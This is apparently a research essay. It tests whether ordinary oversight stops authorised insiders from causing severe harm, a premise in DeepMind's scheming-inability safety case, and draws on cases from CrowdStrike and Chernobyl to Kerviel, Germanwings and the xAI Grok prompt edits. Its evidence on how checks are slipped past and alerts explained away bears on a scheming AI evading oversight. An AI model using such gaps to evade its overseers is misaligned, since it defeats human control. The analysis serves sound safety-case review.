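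It is not known whether anyone died as a result of the outage. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospitals' internet-facing services before, during and after the outage. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. They did not measure what happened to patients.

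CrowdStrike's staff had authorised access, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to cause harm. The error was a mistake in Reason's sense, shared among whoever wrote the definition, the tests and the validator. CrowdStrike's oversight can fairly be criticised as substandard because the company had access to the core of millions of computers and did not release its data files in stages. But its checks were far from token, and much larger companies also treated data as safer than code.

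### Two outages in 2025

On 12 June 2025, much of Google Cloud failed around the world because of a fault in Service Control, a system that checks requests to Google's cloud services against their quotas and policies. Engineers had earlier added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The faulty part of the code never ran during this rollout because it needed a particular kind of policy change to trigger it, according to the passages of Google's incident report that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

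That change came at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time and contained unintended blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again everywhere at once. Google had a staged release process, which CrowdStrike lacked, but used it for the code and not for the data that triggered the fault. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company as saying that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the problem before it reached customers.

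Google did not put a figure on its customers' losses, so there is no good basis for saying that the outage caused more than $1 billion in losses. The outage still bears on DeepMind's argument because, if "internal deployment" covers all of Google, the ordinary oversight in question includes the oversight that failed to stop this change.

Three months later, a failure at the Australian phone company Optus cut people off from Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. Optus had hired the equipment maker Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, devices that filter network traffic. Lynch reports in *Schott review details chain of failures behind Optus September outage* that staff planned the work weeks ahead and rated it low risk. The first 15 upgrades went well.

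The errors in the sixteenth firewall upgrade began in the planning. Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia selected and approved the wrong method, according to RNZ's (2025) report on an independent review led by Kerry Schott for Optus's board. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, draws on the review to explain that Nokia's engineers picked a 2022 procedure that did not include diverting traffic before taking the firewall out of service. Three more Nokia engineers reviewed the choice, and none noticed the missing step.

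Just after midnight on 18 September, a network engineer isolated the firewall and began the upgrade. The network rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls. Both companies' systems raised alerts. Nokia's staff assumed that theirs was a false alarm caused by the upgrade, while Optus's staff asked Nokia whether their alert was connected to the upgrade and did not follow up. The engineers who checked the finished work missed a rising rate of failed calls. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to a few regions.

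Optus took about 13 hours to notice the outage, according to Newell in *Optus triple-0 failure*. By then, around three-quarters of some 600 emergency calls had failed. Optus first linked the outage to four deaths but revised the number to two on police advice, Information Age reported. In July 2026, the Australian Communications and Media Authority took the company to court, alleging that it had breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is more than A$250 million, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026).

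Two deaths are terrible, but they and the largest possible fine are both far below the threshold, so Optus is not a counterexample to the premise as the reviewers would test it. It is a well-described case of authorised contractors accidentally getting a dangerous change past several checks. Those checks were weaker than they might have been because staff had classed the change as having "no impact" and the firewall as low risk. CrowdStrike had made a similar judgement about data files, and Google about policy changes. If an organisation decides how closely to examine a change by how dangerous it looks, misjudging the danger weakens every check that follows.

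### Chernobyl and Lanzhou

Errors that injured thousands of people are easier to find in heavier industries. On the night of 25–26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine prepared a test of reactor 4. They wanted to know whether, after a power cut, the slowing turbine would generate enough electricity to run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started.

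The plan for the Chernobyl test required the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat. A grid controller in Kyiv needed the electricity and delayed the test by about nine hours, so the night shift had to run it. Then the reactor's power fell to around 30 megawatts by accident. The operators raised it to 200 and went ahead. To keep the reaction going, they withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. They began the test at 1:23 a.m. and pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, which displaced water as they moved down and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. In this type of reactor, boiling water also sped up the reaction. The power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds.

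The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry body's account, reports 30 early deaths among operators and firefighters, about 350,000 people evacuated, and about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Those figures put the death toll below 100, though in 2005 an expert group convened by UN agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed. Either way, the accident meets the threshold for severe harm because it caused thousands of casualties. The financial losses also exceed the threshold many times over, since the government of Belarus alone estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion.

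Soviet officials first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. Valery Legasov, who presented their findings in Vienna in August 1986, acknowledged weaknesses in the design but held that only flagrant rule-breaking could have turned them into a disaster (Nuclear Engineering International). The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisory group (INSAG) largely adopted this view in its first report, INSAG-1. An analyst at the agency told reporters that the accident "certainly was human error", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Some experts disagreed even then. Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, argued that a designer should demand as little as possible of an operator, and that "in this task, the designer failed" (Los Angeles Times (1986)).

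The advisory group revised its account in INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after Soviet specialists had released more information. It now gave most weight to the physics of the reactor and the design of the control rods. Tests at another plant in 1983 had shown Soviet engineers that inserting the rods could briefly speed up the reaction, but nobody had made the danger clear to the operators. The group also withdrew some of the accusations against the operators. For example, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. It saw a poor safety culture as the underlying problem, both at Chernobyl and among the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants.

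INSAG-7 still found that the operators' critical actions were badly misjudged, and the IAEA's summary says that the group stood by the general conclusions of its first report. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for his part in the accident, thought the revision did not go far enough. In Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed its account of how the cooling water had behaved. He had an obvious personal interest in the question, but he also had first-hand knowledge of the accident.

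The operators had authorised access, and if they broke rules, they did so to finish a job, so their actions count as human error under the definitions used here. They also worked under supervision, with Dyatlov in the control room, a written test plan and automatic safety systems, some of which they had switched off. But plant managers had treated the test as an electrical matter, and no independent nuclear safety body had examined it. This oversight fell far short of what was ordinary by Western standards, but it may have been normal for Soviet plants. That is more likely if the accident reflected the safety culture of the whole industry.

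In September 2020, the health commission of the Chinese city of Lanzhou reported that a factory there making animal vaccines had used out-of-date disinfectant in July and August 2019. The disinfectant failed to sterilise the factory's waste gas, and wind carried live *Brucella* bacteria to a nearby veterinary research institute and beyond. The bacteria cause brucellosis, an illness with fever and joint pain that can become chronic. By the time of the report, 3,245 people had tested positive and nobody had died.

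That passes the threshold if each of them counts as a casualty, which is debatable because a positive antibody test shows infection, not how ill someone became. It is also unclear from the official account whether staff overlooked the expiry date or knew about it and carried on. Either would be human error, but only the second would be a violation. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, was deadlier, killing at least 64 people. The familiar story that one shift removed an exhaust filter and the next started work without it comes mainly from a defector who was not there, so there is too little reliable evidence to answer the four questions for this case.

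### Is operator error a cause or a symptom?

The change of mind over Chernobyl is part of a long dispute among safety researchers about what "human error" explains. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Knight fits this description well. The moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone, but together they left Knight with several billion dollars of unwanted shares in 45 minutes.

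James Reason distinguished the active failures of operators from latent failures, which designers and managers may have left in the system years earlier. He argued that operators mostly inherit problems that others created. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a problem of control and asks why designers, managers, regulators and operators together failed to keep the system within safe limits. A controller needs an accurate understanding of the system. Chernobyl's operators believed that the shutdown button could only slow the reactor, but in the state they had brought the reactor to, the button could also speed it up.

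The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* that error is a symptom of deeper trouble, so an investigator should start from the error and find out why the act made sense to the person at the time.

Schott's review of the Optus outage blamed "a lack of care about a critical service" and a failure to follow procedure. The blog Surfing Complexity objected that the engineer had correctly carried out the procedure that others had chosen and reviewed. Earlier upgrades of the same kind had not isolated the firewall, but this engineer had doubts and isolated it as a precaution. Optus had also cut a network time limit on emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 to fix an earlier problem with such calls, and this setting made matters worse. The blog argued that calling the engineers careless explains none of this and leaves the next team at the same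 risk.

That criticism is mostly persuasive, but the blog goes too far in claiming that none of the ten listed mistakes involved a failure to follow the process. The first on the list is that engineers did not attend meetings held to assess the effects of the work. Tracing an act back to its circumstances also has no natural stopping point, since the managers who set a bad procedure had circumstances too. And people in a badly designed system still make choices. Chernobyl's operators, for example, could have abandoned the test when the power collapsed. Knight's loss required both a technician's omission and the absence of anything to catch it, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the cause.

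Who was to blame matters little to the premise about staff, because the premise is about what people with ordinary access and supervision are able to bring about. Even if bad design caused these disasters, the operators were still able to act as they did, and ordinary oversight did not stop them. A reactor that can explode when someone presses the shutdown button makes its operators more dangerous, however good their judgement. If anything, Perrow and Leveson make the premise harder to defend, because they count supervision as part of the system that fails.

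Each case is limited as evidence because the same acts would probably not have the same results today. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of Chernobyl's type, and CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs and releases its data files in stages.

Of the six cases, the CrowdStrike outage is the clearest evidence against assuming that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. Chernobyl did far more harm, but whether its oversight was ordinary depends on what it is compared with.

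| Case | Authorised access? | Ordinary oversight in force? | Error or deliberate? | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes | Arguable; weak, and in breach of a new rule | Error, probably a lapse | No; over $460 million, mostly the firm's own money |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | Largely; several layers of tests, no staged release of data | Error, a mistake shared by several people | Yes; an estimated $5.4 billion for large US firms alone |
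| Google Cloud, 2025 | Yes | Yes; staged release of code but not of data | Error | Not shown; no reliable loss figure |
| Optus, 2025 | Yes, as contractors | Yes; three reviewers, alerts and checks after the work | Error, a wrong choice of procedure | No; two linked deaths |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Perhaps normal for Soviet plants, not for Western ones | Error, with some rules broken to finish the job | Yes; about 5,000 cancers and vast costs |
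| Lanzhou, 2019 | Yes | Unclear | Error, possibly a knowing shortcut | Yes, if infections count as casualties |

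## Deliberate misuse by people with authorised access

Deliberate misuse tests DeepMind's claim about sabotage more directly than an accident does, because the person is trying to get past the oversight. The claim doesn't cover the most skilled employees, so the skill each case required also matters.

Two well-documented cases, the trading fraud at Société Générale and the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, meet the outside reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The known insider incidents at AI companies are much smaller.

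### Société Générale, 2005 to 2008

Jérôme Kerviel was a junior trader at Société Générale, hired to profit from small price differences between similar securities, which leaves a bank with little at stake if the whole market moves. From 2005 he secretly bet on the direction of the market instead. The bets were modest at first, but by July 2007 he held about €30 billion of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index. He closed that position in August and built another of similar size in the autumn. By the end of the year he had made €1.5 billion, which he also hid.

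Between 2 and 18 January 2008, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, bet €49 billion that markets would rise. His position was nearly 400 times the €125 million risk limit for his whole eight-person desk. The bank discovered it on the weekend of 19–20 January, sold it over the next three days and lost €6.4 billion. After subtracting the profit Kerviel had hidden, the loss was €4.9 billion, or about $7.2 billion.

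The fullest account of the Kerviel case is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors. The bank had an interest in presenting the loss as one man's crime, but the inspectors strongly criticised its managers. Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and for two and a half months nobody took over supervising Kerviel. During that time he built his first position worth billions, and in March he approved the results of his own main account.

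The manager who arrived in April had no experience of running a trading desk and got little help from his own boss. He checked that the desk stayed within its risk limit, but Kerviel's false entries made the risk look small. He didn't regularly consult the two standard tools that showed how the desk had made its money and what trades it had booked. The inspectors thought doing so would have exposed the fraud.

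Managers had other reasons to examine Kerviel's trading more closely. He reported earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times his figure for 2006 and 59% of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of this to trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors calculated that his authorised strategy had earned about €3 million. In July 2007 a more senior manager learned of two cash loans of €500 million for Kerviel's main account, and asked only whether he needed to renew them. The same manager four times raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays, and accepted his explanation.

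In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex also wrote to the bank twice about Kerviel's trading, and mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. His manager did not react. The bank's own brokerage subsidiary, which handled many of his trades, opened an inquiry that month into the sudden growth in its business. The subsidiary's managers thought it was too early to contact the parent bank, and the inquiry was unfinished when the fraud came to light.

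Société Générale missed at most 63 internal warnings relevant to Kerviel's fraud. In their final report, the bank's inspectors counted 74 alerts between mid-2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10 to it. The figure of 63 excludes the alert that finally exposed Kerviel, which was one of the 39. Press accounts give higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs* gives 75, the total in the table of the inspectors' interim findings, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). The trade press article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* gives 93, which matches neither of the bank's reports.

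Staff closed many of these alerts because Kerviel offered an explanation or corrected the entry they had asked about. They blamed recurring problems in recording trades for another 25 alerts, all from the team that monitored market risk. One employee later admitted that she had not understood what Kerviel told her.

The inspectors found only three cases in which staff in the control departments departed from procedure on a check that could have revealed the fraud. Staff were required to resolve discrepancies, which they did, but not to verify Kerviel's explanations or tell a superior about unusually large anomalies. Several checks that would probably have caught him did not exist. Neglect of duty could therefore explain why Kerviel's managers missed the fraud, but not why most of the people whose job was to check him did.

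A routine calculation of how much capital the bank had to hold led to the discovery of the fraud. In January 2008 it gave a startlingly high figure for one of Kerviel's supposed trading partners. Staff questioned him for several days, and he changed his story about who the partner was. Then a staff member contacted an acquaintance at the bank Kerviel had named and learned that the trade was fictitious.

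### How much skill Kerviel needed

To hide his bets at Société Générale, Kerviel made more than 1,000 false entries in the bank's systems, forged seven e-mails and lied to colleagues for over two years. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* groups this case with Knight Capital and CrowdStrike as "accepted operational changes or oversight failures, not top-human covert behaviour". That is only partly right. Oversight did fail, but Kerviel's colleagues did not know what they were looking at, so they never accepted his bets in the way that CrowdStrike's staff accepted a faulty file.

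Kerviel may also have had help. The inspectors had seen no sign of an accomplice in February 2008, but by May they had found indications that a trading assistant was involved. The assistant worked for a separate department, and his duties included a first check on Kerviel's trades. He had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, and on the last day of 2007 he e-mailed Kerviel a figure very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors could not question him about this because of the criminal investigation, and they left the matter to the courts. The investigating judges sent only Kerviel to trial.

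A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data. He has long said that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while it made money. The inspectors found no evidence that any superior knew how large his positions were or how he hid them. But in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million, because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss. If Kerviel is even partly right, he had to hide less than the inspectors supposed.

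As the inspectors describe it, the case gives DeepMind's argument some support. Kerviel couldn't have built a position this large openly, and he worked hard to hide it. He also knew the bank's controls well because he had started his career in the departments that supported and checked the traders.

But he doesn't look like one of the world's most skilled deceivers. Four of his seven forged e-mails contained anomalies, such as an altered signature, that investigators could spot by comparing the forgeries with genuine e-mails. His explanations often baffled the people who heard them. His activity set off dozens of alerts, and someone finally exposed his story as false by asking the supposed trading partner. He was persistent and well informed, and he was dealing with busy people who had no habit of checking what a trader told them.

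Kerviel's success in getting past oversight is not enough to show that he was exceptionally skilled. If it were, anyone who got past oversight would count as exceptional, and no case could refute the premise that oversight stops everyone else. Skill needs a measure that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as whether the deception would have survived one independent check.

Kerviel's aims made his task harder than a saboteur's would have been. He was misusing his access in the hope of a larger bonus, having received €60,000 for 2006 and asked for €600,000 for 2007. So he had to make money, keep his job and hide large profits as well as losses. A trader who only wanted to hurt the bank would not have needed to do most of that, and Kerviel built the position that caused the loss in less than three weeks.

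France's banking regulator thought the oversight at Société Générale inadequate and fined the bank €4 million in 2008. Three years later, the Swiss bank UBS lost about $2.3 billion through unauthorised bets by Kweku Adoboli, a trader on a similar desk in London, although by then every large bank had good reason to look for traders like Kerviel. Regulators faulted UBS's controls too. Weak supervision of traders seems to have been fairly common at large banks, so it is hard to dismiss Société Générale as an outlier.

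After Kerviel's fraud at Société Générale, the bank's inspectors searched its trading activities worldwide for similar warning signs and examined 315 people more closely. They found nobody else using his methods.

### Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015

On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 of the German airline Germanwings left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. When the captain stepped out of the cockpit, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

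The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, concluded that the Germanwings crash was a "deliberate and planned action" by the co-pilot, Lubitz, who had decided to kill himself, according to China Daily's *Germanwings crash caused deliberately by mentally ill copilot* (2016). This was sabotage in the strict sense, because Lubitz meant to destroy the aircraft, and the number of deaths alone meets the threshold for severe harm.

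Airline pilots work under much closer supervision than most office staff. Regulators license them, doctors examine them regularly, and two of them normally share the controls. Lubitz held a valid medical certificate, which noted that he had suffered from severe depression during his training. Between examinations, the system relied on pilots to report any decline in their own health. BEA's *Accident Airbus A320 registered D-AIPX operated by Germanwings on 24 March 2015* (2016) states that he was suffering from a severe mental disorder and had not reported it.

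Private doctors knew Lubitz was ill, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. They did not inform the aviation authorities because the rules on medical confidentiality were unclear, according to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*. German regulations gave doctors no clear guidance on when a danger to the public outweighs a patient's privacy. Lubitz also had reasons to stay silent, according to the accident summary *Germanwings*. He probably feared losing his career, and he had no insurance that would have covered the lost income.

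Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, but here the locked door protected an insider by keeping the captain out. The BEA made 11 safety recommendations, mostly on pilots' mental health, confidentiality and support for pilots who fear for their careers, but did not recommend changing the door.

Lubitz needed far less skill than Kerviel. He hid an illness by not mentioning it to his employer and had to be alone for about ten minutes. This took some planning, but nothing close to the stealth of the best human deceivers. A defender of DeepMind's premise could point out that few employees are in a position to kill 150 people with nobody able to intervene, which is a good reason not to expect similar disasters in an ordinary office. It also means that safety depended on what the job allowed one person to do alone, so a safety case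 would have to show that no employee or AI system has comparable power.

The danger was already known in 2015. In November 2013 the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight deliberately crashed it while the co-pilot was out of the cockpit, according to the official investigation, killing 33 people. American airlines already required another crew member to enter the cockpit when a pilot left, but European rules still allowed the remaining pilot to stay there alone.

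Within days of the Germanwings crash, several airlines adopted the two-person rule, and on 27 March 2015 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that all European airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit. In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule across its airlines in 2017.

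Pilots' unions and airlines had argued that the rule brought risks, because the door had to open more often and for longer, and more people gained access to the cockpit. It was also doubtful whether a flight attendant could recognise a dangerous action in time or stop a determined pilot. These are serious objections, and deliberate crashes are so rare that nobody could measure whether the rule prevented any. European regulators instead required airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before they start flying and to offer them confidential support.

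As a result, some European airlines again allow a pilot to be alone at the controls. That may well be the right decision, but it rests on a judgement that very few pilots will want to do harm, not on confidence that anyone would stop one who did.

### Insider incidents at xAI and Google

The premise concerns an AI company, so incidents at AI companies are closer to it than incidents in banking or aviation. Neither of the two best-documented sets of events reached the threshold for severe harm or, on the public evidence, came near it.

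Elon Musk's company xAI gives its chatbot, Grok, a set of standing instructions called a system prompt. In February 2025, users found that these included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for approval, apparently thinking it would help.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

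xAI did not name the person responsible in May or explain the motive. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised, and can't tell whether it was misuse or a shortcut by someone who believed it was harmless. Either way, one person had altered the public behaviour of a widely used AI product, three months after a similar failure. Users noticed quickly because the answers were so strange. A subtler change might have lasted much longer.

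The Google case is better documented because it went to trial. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined the company in 2019. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models. While still employed at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for one Chinese technology company and founded another, without telling Google about either. Prosecutors also alleged that he had a colleague make it look as if he was at the office when he was in China.

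The transfers began in May 2022. Google did not discover them until around the end of 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

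The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

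The judge gave inconsistent accounts of Ding's skill. In the August ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", as Mint reports. Neither description suggests that Ding was exceptionally good at concealment.

Restitution is a poor measure of what the secrets were worth, but nobody has shown a loss anywhere near $1 billion. The case is still awkward for DeepMind because Google's own oversight missed a long series of deliberate transfers by an engineer with legitimate access. The harm from such a theft depends largely on what the files contain, and the next thief might take something more dangerous than data centre designs. Google may have tightened its controls since 2023, but Google DeepMind needed to explain this recent failure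 at its parent company when it judged in April 2026 that its baseline controls deal effectively with insiders who might misuse its most dangerous models.

### Organisations that trust their own staff

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two American scholars of nuclear security, studied why organisations fail to stop insiders. Nuclear operators rarely publish details of their incidents, so Bunn and Sagan also drew on cases from armies, intelligence agencies, laboratories and businesses. They published the results in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) and in an edited book, *Insider Threats* (2016).

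*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, lists ten mistakes, the first of which is to assume that serious insider problems are "not in my organization". Their main example is the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards in 1984. Both men were Sikhs, and earlier that year Gandhi had sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh site. Officials recognised the danger, but she kept Sikh guards, and one of the killers had protected her for years.

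Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on background checks, because someone who is loyal when hired can change later. They add that organisations often fail to act on red flags. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, colleagues had heard him make alarming statements, but his superiors still gave him good evaluations. People hesitate to report a colleague, and a manager who does may be more likely to get into trouble than to be thanked. Other mistakes they list include relying on a single protective measure, ruling out conspiracies among staff and assuming that people follow the security rules.

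In the earlier cases, too, the organisation relied on the person it was supposed to be checking. Kerviel's manager told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions, and aviation authorities trusted pilots to report their own illnesses.

An organisation's confidence in its staff is weak evidence that its oversight works, since an employer with an undiscovered malicious insider will usually feel as confident as one without. DeepMind's appeal to history is open to this objection.

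Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which protection had failed, so their guide can't show how often organisations that trust their staff come to harm. Many organisations trust their staff for decades without a disaster. Bunn and Sagan argue that resentful employees are more dangerous, and that treating people fairly is part of security. They advise combining several kinds of protection and testing them, so that safety doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a colleague, but they don't recommend suspecting everyone.

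### How long fraud lasts and what uncovers it

Employee fraud, unlike sabotage, is common enough to count. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases every two years. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, according to Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year*. The median loss was $104,000, but a small number of very large frauds raised the average to about $1.46 million. One fraud in five cost more than $1 million.

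Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in a study by the ACFE, almost three times the share uncovered by internal audits, the next most common method, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. In the study's previous edition, *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the share uncovered by tips was also 43%.

These figures suggest that formal checks catch less than one might expect, and that detection depends heavily on a colleague noticing something odd and deciding to speak up. Whether this counts as ordinary oversight depends partly on the definition, because a confidential hotline is a control set up by the employer but a conversation that makes someone suspicious is not.

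The sample includes only cases that ACFE members investigated, so it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that employers handled quietly. The undiscovered frauds may have lasted longer than 12 months, and no tip exposed them. The data also don't measure how many thefts the controls prevented, since an employee who considers stealing but decides against it doesn't become a case. ACFE reports that organisations with anti-fraud controls had lower losses and found frauds sooner, but those organisations may also be better run in other ways, which could explain the difference.

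Most of these frauds are also thousands of times smaller than the threshold for severe harm. Oversight that misses a theft of $100,000 might still stop one of $1 billion, because a larger theft usually leaves more traces. But Kerviel's fraud is a reason not to rely on this, since staff noticed dozens of traces and explained them away. Slow detection also matters more for some acts than others. An employer can survive a year of padded invoices, but on the Germanwings flight, detection even an hour later would have been too late to help.

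## What incident history can and cannot prove

CrowdStrike's faulty file, Kerviel's hidden bets at Société Générale and the Germanwings crash all did severe harm, and in each case ordinary oversight failed to stop someone with authorised access. It is tempting to conclude at once that DeepMind's safety case fails. But that argument has several steps, and some are much weaker than others:

1. People with authorised access have caused severe harm under ordinary oversight.
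2. **So** it is false that such people cannot cause severe harm.
3. **So** they cause it often enough to matter.
4. **So** someone who wanted to cause it could do so without exceptional stealth.

If even one of these cases is genuine, then people can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. Claims about how often this happens and whether the harm is deliberate each need separate evidence.

### One case is enough to refute "cannot"

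Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show that a computer system is secure, though a failure can show that it isn't, because the failure may not have happened yet. The same applies to oversight. Knight Capital's old Power Peg code sat in its router for years before anything triggered it, and throughout that time the firm could have pointed to a clean record.

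A single case is little evidence of frequency, though. The CrowdStrike outage shows that such an event can happen, but it would show this equally well whether such events happened somewhere in the economy every month or once in 50 years. Herley also distinguishes what can happen from what will, and notes that few people would dispute that much of what can happen never does.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* concludes that the need for top human-level stealth "is not established". It does not estimate how often oversight fails, because its cases could not support an estimate. A defender of the premise can replace "cannot" with a narrower claim that is consistent with the known cases. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends this for security claims in general, much as scientists revise a theory after a failed prediction.

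### Why rates need denominators

Investigators wrote long reports on Knight and Société Générale because those firms had lost fortunes. Nobody writes such a report when a reviewer spots a bad change and sends it back. A collection of disasters can therefore show how oversight fails, but not what share of dangerous acts it lets through. Estimating that share also requires counting the dangerous acts that caused no harm.

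Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are one of the few kinds of insider harm whose rate can be estimated, because the number of flights is known. In intersec's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023), transport security researchers Brian Michael Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth documented six such crashes, which killed 572 people, in more than a billion commercial flights over 40 years. That is at most about one crash per 170 million flights.

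Even this count is uncertain, because governments and pilots' associations almost always dispute a finding of pilot suicide. Official crash statistics traditionally leave out intentional acts, according to Insurance Journal's *Murder-Suicides by Pilots Are Increasing Share of Aviation Fatalities* (2022). That article's death toll evidently includes Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished in 2014 with 239 people on board. Jenkins and Butterworth left that flight out.

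Two more crashes may belong on the list. American data show that someone or something moved both fuel switches to "cutoff" on a China Eastern jet in 2022 before it crashed and killed 132 people, but China has not published a final report, according to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* (2026). Investigators of the 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260, had found no defect in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). Their final report was still pending, so the crash can't yet be counted or ruled out. Adding all three would raise the total from six to nine, but the rate would still be below one in 100 million flights.

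A list of crashes also omits the attempts that failed. In October 2023 an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air flight tried to shut down both engines, and the crew stopped him. Without a count of such cases, nobody can say how often a determined pilot succeeds.

Near misses could fill part of the gap, but people can interpret them in opposite ways. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launch, but shuttles kept landing safely despite the damage. Each landing could be evidence that the shuttle tolerated foam strikes, or a warning. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died. A near miss is almost as good evidence as an accident that severe harm is possible. It is evidence of good oversight only if someone can identify the safeguard that prevented the harm.

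Counting the times an organisation could have failed but didn't is a poor test of its safety. The organisational researcher Karlene Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation passes this test, because one can imagine a failure in every second of a dangerous activity. They argue for comparing accident rates for a particular activity over a common period.

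### Whether an accident refutes a claim about sabotage

There is a good argument that accidents are evidence about whether oversight would stop deliberate harm. CrowdStrike's staff were not deceiving anyone, so the outage shows that a destructive change could get past the company's checks without any skill in deception. Barrett and colleagues write that what mattered in this case and at Knight was "access to a privileged operational pathway and the failure of ordinary controls". CrowdStrike's controls examined the file and not its author's motives, so the same file would have crashed the same computers if someone had written it out of spite.

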